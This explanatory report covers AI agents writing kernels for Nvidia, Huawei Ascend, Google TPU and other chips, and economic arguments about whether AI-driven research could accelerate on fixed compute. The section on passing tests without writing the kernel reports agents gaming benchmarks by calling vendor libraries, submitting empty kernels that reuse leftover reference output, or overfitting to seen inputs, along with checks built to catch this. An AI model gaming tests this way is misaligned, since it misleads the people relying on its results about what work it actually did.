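A small developer could support a second kind of chip more cheaply if AI agents did the engineering, most of which is writing and tuning kernels. In mid-2025, AI models wrote correct kernels for Nvidia chips about half the time on a first attempt and almost never for Huawei's. By 2026, the best agents wrote correct kernels for most of the chips researchers tried, but many of these kernels were slow.

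### How an agent writes a kernel

An agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run programs. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a description of an operation, a slow but correct PyTorch version, some test inputs and an empty function to fill in. The agent wrote a first version, compiled it and submitted it to an evaluator, which checked the output against the PyTorch version and timed it. The agent looked for the mistake if the output was wrong; otherwise, it ran a profiler, a tool that records where the chip spends its time, and rewrote the slowest part. Each agent had 350 rounds per task, and the evaluator kept each agent's fastest correct version.

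Some of the largest gains come from changing the method of calculation. In one task, Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, updates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix five times. Each update multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and uses the result to change it, so the five updates take ten large multiplications. The expert method combines several updates in 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and changes the large matrix only twice. It needs four large multiplications plus some square ones, and each square one takes about 37% as much arithmetic as a large one.

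An agent that keeps improving one version of the code can get stuck. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a tree of all the correct versions, including slow ones, because a slow version may become the fastest after a few more changes.

### Few examples and strict memory rules

The same loop works on an unfamiliar chip, but the agent starts from a worse first draft. Models learn to program largely from public code, and there is far more of it for Nvidia's CUDA than for Huawei's AscendC or Google's Pallas. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 74.8% of failed AscendC compilations produced the error "no member named", which usually means the model called a function that doesn't exist. When writing softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, one model called a ready-made softmax function that AscendC doesn't have.

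Ascend's memory rules make kernels easy to get wrong. Besides copying data by hand, the programmer has to keep blocks of data in the chip's main on-chip buffer aligned to 32 bytes (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *AscendCraft*). A row of 100 16-bit numbers takes 200 bytes, so the kernel has to pad it to 224 and keep the padding out of the result, whereas a CUDA kernel can read the 100 numbers without padding.

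Correct code may still run slowly if the rows of data it processes have an awkward length. Gao, Pan and colleagues explain in *CANN Bench* (2026) that Ascend moves data fastest when each row is a multiple of 512 bytes, or 256 16-bit numbers. A row of 1,024 such numbers fits this rule, but a row of 1,009 doesn't.

### Models in 2025

MultiKernelBench (Wen et al., July 2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks on each of three platforms. Each prompt included one worked example, a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. The models couldn't test or revise their code. The table gives the best first-attempt result from any of the seven.

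| Chip and language | Compiled | Correct | Faster than ordinary PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L20, CUDA | 97.5% | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B2, AscendC | 10.2% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Google TPU v2, Pallas | 99.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |

Pallas code nearly always compiled because Pallas is built on Python, where many mistakes appear only when the program runs.

Better examples helped a lot, which suggests that lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. When the example came from the same category as the task, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from solving none of the 17 matrix multiplication tasks on Ascend to solving six, though all six kernels were slower than PyTorch's.

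Some of the speed gains on Nvidia chips came from a weak baseline. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by a full matrix. The PyTorch version did the whole multiplication, including the zeros. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead multiplied each row of the full matrix by the matching diagonal entry. This is a real improvement, but most engineers would have done the same.

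The models did much better when they could see the compiler's error messages. In *NPUEval* (Kalade and Schelle, July 2025), models wrote 102 kernels for the small AI accelerator in AMD's laptop chips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 21.6% of the tests on its first attempt and 73.5% after up to five rounds of compiler feedback.

However, many of those correct kernels were slow. AMD's accelerator has a vector unit, which processes many numbers at once, and a scalar unit, which processes them one at a time. After a few compiler errors, models often stopped using the vector unit and wrote a plain loop instead. The vector unit was busy for roughly 10% of the running time on average, counting failed kernels as zero, while the best open-source kernels usually reach 10% to 30%. Kalade and Schelle didn't test Nvidia chips, so we can't tell from their results how much of the weakness was specific to AMD's.

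### Writing for Ascend in two steps

AscendCraft, from January 2026, raised the success rate on Ascend by having a model first write each kernel in a simpler language. The language resembles Triton and hides the padding rules, but the model must still choose tile sizes and specify when to copy data in and out. The model then translates the kernel into AscendC in up to four stages. After each stage, the system compiles the code and returns any errors.

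On 52 tasks from MultiKernelBench, 90.4% of the kernels were correct, compared with 13.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote AscendC directly. Gao and colleagues cite a similar increase, from 11% to 83%, for a system that stores what it learns from earlier attempts.

The kernels were more often correct than fast. Of the 52, 24 ran at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on Ascend, and nine were either wrong or less than a fifth as fast. The test left out matrix multiplication and convolution because Ascend's matrix unit has a more complex programming interface, so it did not cover the kernels that matter most to language models.

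Wen and colleagues also tried two kernels for a new model design from DeepSeek. Both automatic versions worked on the first pass and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch. An experienced AscendC programmer then spent a day improving them with a language model's help, which raised the speeds to 15.9 and 7.2 times PyTorch's. The automatic versions were therefore about 42% as fast as the improved ones.

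### One agent on six kinds of chip

The broadest comparison is *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which had agents write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on an Nvidia A100 and five other chips, two of them unnamed. The table compares Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, with AutoKernel, an agent designed for kernels, running the Chinese model GLM-5.0. Speed is relative to each chip's existing PyTorch kernels and covers only the kernels that passed.

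| Chip | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code was about as reliable on most of the other chips as on Nvidia's, probably largely because it used the same language on all of them. Even with one attempt and no feedback, Opus 4.6 got 39% right on Nvidia and 37% to 46% on the others, a far smaller gap than the one between CUDA and AscendC in 2025.

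The remaining trouble came from the software underneath Triton. Moore Threads' software repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent can work around such problems, but this takes more time and tokens. For the 110 operations, Claude Code used 84 million tokens over nine hours on Nvidia, and 173 million tokens over 18 hours on Platform A. At the study's average price of about $1.30 per million tokens, that is roughly $110 and $230. Opus probably costs more than the average model, but even several times these amounts would be small compared with an engineer's pay.

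Correct kernels could still be too slow to use. On Platform A, Claude Code's ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. On Nvidia, Zang and colleagues also tested the agents on 50 operations from cuBLAS, Nvidia's hand-tuned library. Claude Code got 94% of them right, at about half the library's speed. It did worst on 50 specialized operations from the serving program vLLM, getting 68% right, but those kernels were about as fast as the originals. Most of these figures come from a single run per agent, so differences of a few points mean little.

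### Passing the test without writing the kernel

An agent rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass without writing a kernel. Gao and colleagues describe submissions to an earlier Nvidia benchmark that called Nvidia's own library. Others ran an empty kernel whose output memory still held the correct answer from the reference program.

Zang and colleagues catch some of these by running each submission again with its kernel emptied. If the output doesn't change, the kernel didn't produce it. Their checks stopped 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. A model can also write code that works only on the test inputs it has seen. The plan for CANN Bench is therefore to keep 80 of its 100 test cases per operation secret, and *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden tests to the earlier Nvidia benchmark.

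Gao and colleagues also score speed in a way that is less sensitive to a weak baseline. For each of 1,060 test cases on Ascend, they calculate the shortest time the chip could possibly take, T_limit, and measure the time of the existing kernel, T_base. A new kernel that takes time T scores

score = (T_base − T_limit) / ((T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit))

If the existing kernel takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 4, a new kernel scores 0.5 at 10 milliseconds, 0.67 at 7, and 1 at 4. They have not published scores for any AI model.

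Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, measured how close agents' kernels came to a chip's limit. They took 30 operations from the records of Alibaba's data centers and weighted each by its share of the chips' time. The agents had to write kernels for a non-Nvidia chip in FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training data. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the chip's limit. Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly more kernels right but reached only 5.9%.

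The gap was widest when the chip's arithmetic speed was the limit. Opus 4.7's typical kernel reached 21% of the limit when memory was the bottleneck and 0.9% when arithmetic was. Using all of a chip's arithmetic units takes careful tiling and scheduling, and the agents were worse at this than at making full use of the memory.

Many kernels passed the tests by calling PyTorch to do the work. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max wrote correct kernels 84.8% of the time, but only 43.8% of the running time was spent in FlyDSL code. Calling PyTorch is sensible for getting a working program, but not for porting the kernel, since the new chip may have no fast PyTorch version to call.

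No agent's typical kernel beat the one Alibaba was already using, although Opus 4.7 came within 1%. Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a library of 298 example kernels and 244 documents on optimization, and a fixed routine for profiling and revising. On three operations, both models then beat the kernels in use by 6% to 31%. On one of these operations, Opus 4.7 had started out about 25 times slower because it had relied on PyTorch. The test covered only one input size per operation, and the team that ran it also built the library.

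### Comparison with expert code

The most recent models can write faster kernels than experts have, at least on Nvidia chips. D2K-Bench, from October 2026, has 26 tasks on Nvidia's B200, including attention and the Muon task. A score of 1 matches the speed of the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote, and the expert kernels score 2.33. Li and colleagues ran each model once on its own and once with an expert's written explanation of a good design, which included no code.

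| Model | Alone | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Without advice, GPT-6 Astra was 15% faster than the experts, while Opus 4.8 reached only 59% of expert speed. With advice, Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts, so it could carry out a good design much better than it could invent one. For a developer moving to a new chip, a few pages of expert advice may be almost as useful as an expert's code.

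The comparison may slightly favor the agents, because they could time their kernels on the exact inputs used for scoring, while the experts' code came from software meant to handle many cases.

It also shows why a speedup over PyTorch means little. Ordinary PyTorch scores 0.056, which makes the experts' code about 42 times as fast. An agent's code could run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still be less than a quarter as fast as the experts' code.

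D2K-Bench covers a single Nvidia chip, and the latest Claude model in the comparison of six chips was Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's lead over experts may therefore not carry over to Ascend, where it would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Use at AI companies

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, had made a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final training runs in 2024, so a 1% saving would have been worth about $5 million.

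Meta described a similar system, KernelEvolve, in late 2025. It writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for Meta's own accelerators, and Meta says it has cut the work from weeks to hours. The Shenzhen team that post-trained V4-Pro also used an agent on some of its Ascend kernels.

Companies that sell less common chips have a particular reason to want such agents. Gao and colleagues at Huawei say new model designs and number formats are creating operations faster than people can write kernels for them.

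### How much faster kernels can make a system

Kernel speedups face two limits, the first of which is the chip's maximum speed. A kernel running at 50% of that maximum can at most double in speed, while one running at 10.7% could in principle become about nine times as fast.

This limit assumes that the kernel does the same arithmetic as the PyTorch version. In D2K-Bench, some Muon kernels ran faster than the limit Li and colleagues calculated from the PyTorch version, because they used a method that needed fewer large multiplications. An agent that finds a better method can therefore get past the old limit, but the new method has its own limit.

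The other limit is the share of the running time that the kernel takes. If a kernel takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If kernels take 20% of the running time and become instant, the other 80% remains and the program runs only 1.25 times as fast. AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster and saved 1% of training time, which is consistent with the kernel originally taking about 5% of that time.

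| Kernels' share of running time | Whole program if they run twice as fast | Whole program if they are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times as fast | 1.05 times as fast |
| 20% | 1.11 times | 1.25 times |
| 64% | 1.47 times | 2.78 times |

The last row is the share of the five heaviest operations in Yang and colleagues' records from Alibaba. Agents therefore gain most by working on a few heavy kernels. Brodsky and colleagues made softmax 2.83 times as fast in Google's Gemma 4 E2B model, but if softmax took 5% of the model's running time, the model would run only about 3% faster.

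### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of faster progress that doesn't sustain itself a "growth spurt." Kernel tuning can cause one. The Shenzhen team's tuning, for example, got 2.9 times as much computation from the same chips. If a developer could do the same for all its training, it would gain about 7 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, or half a year of progress at the frontier. If that gain came over six months, on top of the usual 14 points a year, progress would run at about twice its normal pace and then fall back. A second gain of that size would take the Shenzhen team's chips from 34% to 100% of their peak, which no real program reaches.

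The gain on chips with mature software is smaller. Making a program 1.25 times as fast is worth about 1.5 points, or five weeks of progress.

Each new chip or model design can bring another spurt, because its kernels start out badly tuned. Faster porting mainly gets developers these gains sooner. Suppose a developer replaces its chips every 24 months, and new chips run at a third of their tuned speed until the port is finished. If porting takes six months, the developer gets 83% of the computation the chips could have done in those two years. If agents cut porting to one month, it gets 97%, which is about 17% more computation. Instant porting would add only another 3%.

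## Would AI research stall for lack of compute?

Faster kernels get more output from a developer's chips until they approach their rated speed. Better training methods and model designs have no such obvious ceiling, and AI systems have begun to work on those as well. If each improved system could find the next improvement sooner, AI progress could keep speeding up on the chips already installed. The main doubt is whether AI research can go faster without more experiments, which take compute.

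### Improvement without new chips

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes an early case. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, the small model that guesses tokens ahead in speculative decoding. The changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol also rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. At that lower cost, the same chips can produce 25% more tokens, and some of those tokens can go to AI systems that do research.

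Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software could bring faster and faster progress even if the amount of hardware stayed constant. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

The objection is that AI researchers would not have enough compute to test their ideas. People usually can't work out in advance whether a new training method will help, so they have to try it. A million AI researchers could propose a million methods, but they would have to test them all on the same chips. New ideas also become harder to find, so progress would slow down once the AI researchers were using the chips as well as possible.

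Developers spend heavily on experiments. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs. That work covers experiments of all sizes, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released, so the share for experiments alone is somewhat lower. Epoch AI concludes that learning from others doesn't remove the need for experiments. Companies behind the frontier ought to need fewer because they can copy what works, and MiniMax, with the highest share for final runs, fits that idea. But Z.ai spent about as large a share on other work as OpenAI did.

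Compute is probably also the largest research cost. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Even if all of the remaining $2.9 billion had paid for researchers, compute would have been 59% of the research budget.

Heavy spending on compute doesn't settle whether research would stall with less of it, though. Companies may buy a lot of compute because it is the cheapest way to make progress, and they might manage with much less if researchers were cheap and plentiful.

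### Replacing compute with labor

Economists describe this kind of trade with a formula for the combined effect of two inputs. Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labor (the thinking done by people and AI systems), and γ is the weight on compute. Research effort F is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use F = K^γ × L^(1−γ) instead.

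Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labor rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100), and research effort rises to 1.98. If σ is 2, the formula becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², and research effort rises to about 30. The table gives the results for other amounts of labor.

| Labor, with compute fixed at 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.833 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
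|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is below 1, adding labor while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. With equal weights on labor and compute, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level. The value of σ makes little difference when labor rises tenfold, but a very large difference when it rises ten-thousandfold.

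Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection that a lack of compute would hold back AI research, then answers it. Epoch AI researchers had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research worked like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of researchers would speed it up only about fivefold without more compute. Estimates from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum speedup anywhere between 2 and 100 times.

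### When growth would become explosive

Better software could supply more labor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) suppose that an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher can. The number of copies a company can run depends on its inference compute, its algorithmic efficiency (A), and the compute each copy needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

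Efficiency then improves according to an equation close to the one in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

As before, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Growth is explosive if the growth rate of A keeps rising without any increase in compute or human staff. Whitfill and Wu show that whether this happens depends on σ.

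| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ) × λ > β |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |

If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling. After that, the growth rate of A depends only on A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless β is negative. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find, and human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. If σ is above 1, labor can eventually substitute for compute, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The outcome then depends on whether that growth outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

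*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists rough estimates of λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They include 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate is above 1, so growth would be explosive if σ were above 1. With equal weights and σ = 1, explosive growth requires λ/β above 2. The language model estimate is just below that, but its range of 1.07 to 3.21 includes values on both sides of 2.

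### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the formula for research effort implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A company with a σ of 0.5 would buy about three times as much compute per employee, and compute would take a smaller share of its budget. With a σ of 2 it would buy 100 times as much, and the share would grow.

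The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with each of the 27 observations covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, was 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could easily replace compute.

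The second version of the estimate counts experiments instead of FLOP. Researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the company's largest training runs, and those runs have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore define the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as

E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x is how many times smaller an experiment can be while still teaching a developer as much, so x is 1,000 if a run a thousandth of the size is as informative. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

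The two versions diverge because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of an experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment the size of the largest run costs 100 times as much. When companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute, they appear in the first version to be switching to a cheaper input, and in the second to be paying ever more for something they can't do without.

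The salary and staffing data are patchy, and the headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Research compute is the worst measured. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because *The Information* had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu, who count only final runs as training, estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on training that year.

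Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But the second version defines the number of experiments by that ratio, so fixing it assumes that every company ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, apart from changes in x. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate is also fragile. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58, which implies no ceiling, to 0.89, which implies one. The change would matter less than it sounds, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300 times the starting level. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

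Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate more than it should have if the first version were correct, which is evidence against that version. The second version is hardly more trustworthy because of the way it counts experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

They suggest that an AI company could settle the matter by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their results. That would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

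### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought responds that research depends on the number of experiments, not the amount of FLOP, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method doubles efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, research effort also doubles for any value of σ, even if labor and experiments are poor substitutes. The condition for explosive growth then becomes λ > β.

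This works if an experiment can stay at the same level of capability while needing less compute, but not if researchers have to experiment near the frontier, because developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models. The frontier run and the experiments then become more powerful by the same factor, and the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. So the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small runs.

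In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. If researchers could learn just as much from runs a thousandth the size, the same money would have paid for about 9,000 sets of runs at that size. But that gain would come only once, and the number of experiments could keep growing on fixed hardware only if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones.

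So far, the evidence suggests that small runs are an unreliable guide to what works at large scale. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods looked better than others with little compute but were worse with a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. A researcher who tested only small models would have missed much of this progress.

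A shortage of training compute could also hold back AI if better methods help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods, and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

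They also give a more hopeful explanation of the same finding. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on small models. If compute were frozen, they would look harder, and AI researchers might find gains that nobody had searched for. No experiment has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

AI could also choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. Anthropic researchers compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. These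 are guesses from a small group, but they suggest that judgment matters a great deal.

Better judgment about which experiments to run can help only so much, though. If one experiment in ten now teaches researchers something useful, perfect choices would give them at most ten times as many useful results from the same chips. The experiments GPT-5.6 Sol ran on its draft model also used unusually little compute, because a draft model is small. Testing a new design for the main model would take far more compute per attempt.

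Forethought also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could. If algorithmic progress required such experiments, it should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't.

This is a good argument against a very low σ, but it has two problems. First, the leading developers took a growing share of the world's chips, so they lost fewer experiments than the world as a whole. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold, so the number of frontier-sized runs it could do fell by only about a fifth a year. Second, estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to rule out a slowdown. Staff numbers at leading developers also grew two- to threefold a year over the same period,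 and if the extra people made up for the missing experiments, labor was already replacing compute to some degree.

Forethought also replies that σ tends to be higher over long periods, because businesses reorganize to use whatever they have in abundance. An economy may take decades to do this, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks. This would probably take longer if they had to find new ways to test ideas, since those methods need testing too.

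Forethought's sharpest criticism is that the formula is being applied far outside the range of the data. Economists usually estimate σ from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labor by thousands or more, so the estimates are weak evidence of what would happen. The same problem applies to Forethought's own preferred range for σ, roughly 0.83 to 1, which rests mainly on the judgment that a ceiling below about 30 times today's speed is implausibly low.

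Forethought says the value of σ within this range makes little difference until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort about 32 times if σ is 1 and about 10 times if σ is 0.83. That threefold difference is fairly large, but both figures are far above today's pace, so compute wouldn't prevent a big initial speed-up unless ideas quickly became harder to find. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software-only jump within a year at 10% to 40%.

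### A threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid σ by measuring the whole effect of better AI on research at once. Their question is whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. The condition is

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of log efficiency > 1

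The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, so the return is 1. They use the ECI slope of 6.5 for the last term. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, which means that an AI model scoring one ECI point higher must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

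Suppose a new method raises efficiency by 1%. At a slope of 6.5, the next model gains 0.065 ECI points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%, which is enough to raise efficiency by another 1%. If each point makes research only 9% more productive, research effort rises by about 0.6%, and the efficiency gain shrinks with each round.

The 9% estimate comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded.

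That survey covered engineers using another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points and the fourfold gain don't quite match. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overestimated the gain. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required engineers to become more than nine times as productive.

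Research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because research requires experiments as well as labor. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If σ is 1 and labor has a weight of one third, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The current state may therefore be further from the threshold than a comparison of 9% with 15% would imply.

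### What could move the two numbers

The threshold depends on how much of the ECI's yearly rise comes from better methods. At a slope of 6.5, tripling efficiency each year adds about 7 points a year. Dividing the growth of research effort (1.1 a year in natural logs) by 7.1 gives the 15% threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate a slope of about 4 and sixfold yearly growth in efficiency, which also implies about 7 points a year and so nearly the same threshold. If better methods had supplied only 3.5 points a year, the threshold would be 31%. It would fall to about 8%, below the estimate of 9%, only if better methods had supplied all 14 points and growth in compute none.

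The 9% gain per point is an average, and the gain has probably been rising. Suppose engineers became 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points, then multiplied their productivity by a further 3.1 over the next eight. The total gain would still be about fourfold, but the gain over the last eight points would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

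OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, in which AI systems write and run code for its staff, grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% six months earlier. The rise suggests that AI had become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers, since companies spend more on an input when they expect more from it.

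OpenAI points out that such figures don't measure research progress. Internal token use by agents grew only about 22-fold over the same six months, so either each token took more compute or the two figures cover different work. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 16 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's own set of AI research tasks, which included debugging, kernel writing and improving another model. But success on predefined tasks doesn't show how much faster a whole research program goes.

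Spending on AI researchers gives another estimate of the middle term. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 1% times their share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends 10% of its total research budget, including staff and experiments, on running AI researchers, each point would therefore raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For a point to raise it by 15%, that share would have to be at least half.

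OpenAI published the growth of the share but not its size, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to half. The rise may also have raised the threshold, because more AI researchers mean that research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If algorithmic efficiency has only kept its old pace, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. If efficiency has sped up in response, the threshold may not have moved.

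The calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which developers can spend on more chips. It also assumes that the gain from better methods carries over to every kind of research. AI might become very good at work that a computer can check, such as tuning kernels, while people still have to do the rest. That would bring another temporary burst of growth rather than self-sustaining acceleration.

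### The compute that AI researchers run on

Tadepalli's calculation concerns a different shortage, the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. Even if they never needed to do experiments, a fixed stock of chips could run only so many of them.

Most models of AI research treat labor as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would equal one of the field's leading researchers. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Capability is that share, and efficiency is AI's research output per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

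An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks with the same number of chips, so doubling its tasks halves the labor available for each.

Tadepalli measures each as a return, which has to be above 1:

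efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1−σ) × growth in research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. All growth rates are in natural logs per year. Efficiency grew at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, based on four estimates that include the falling cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond. Research effort grew at 0.86, the rate at which leading developers added staff. The efficiency return is the ratio of these two rates, 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

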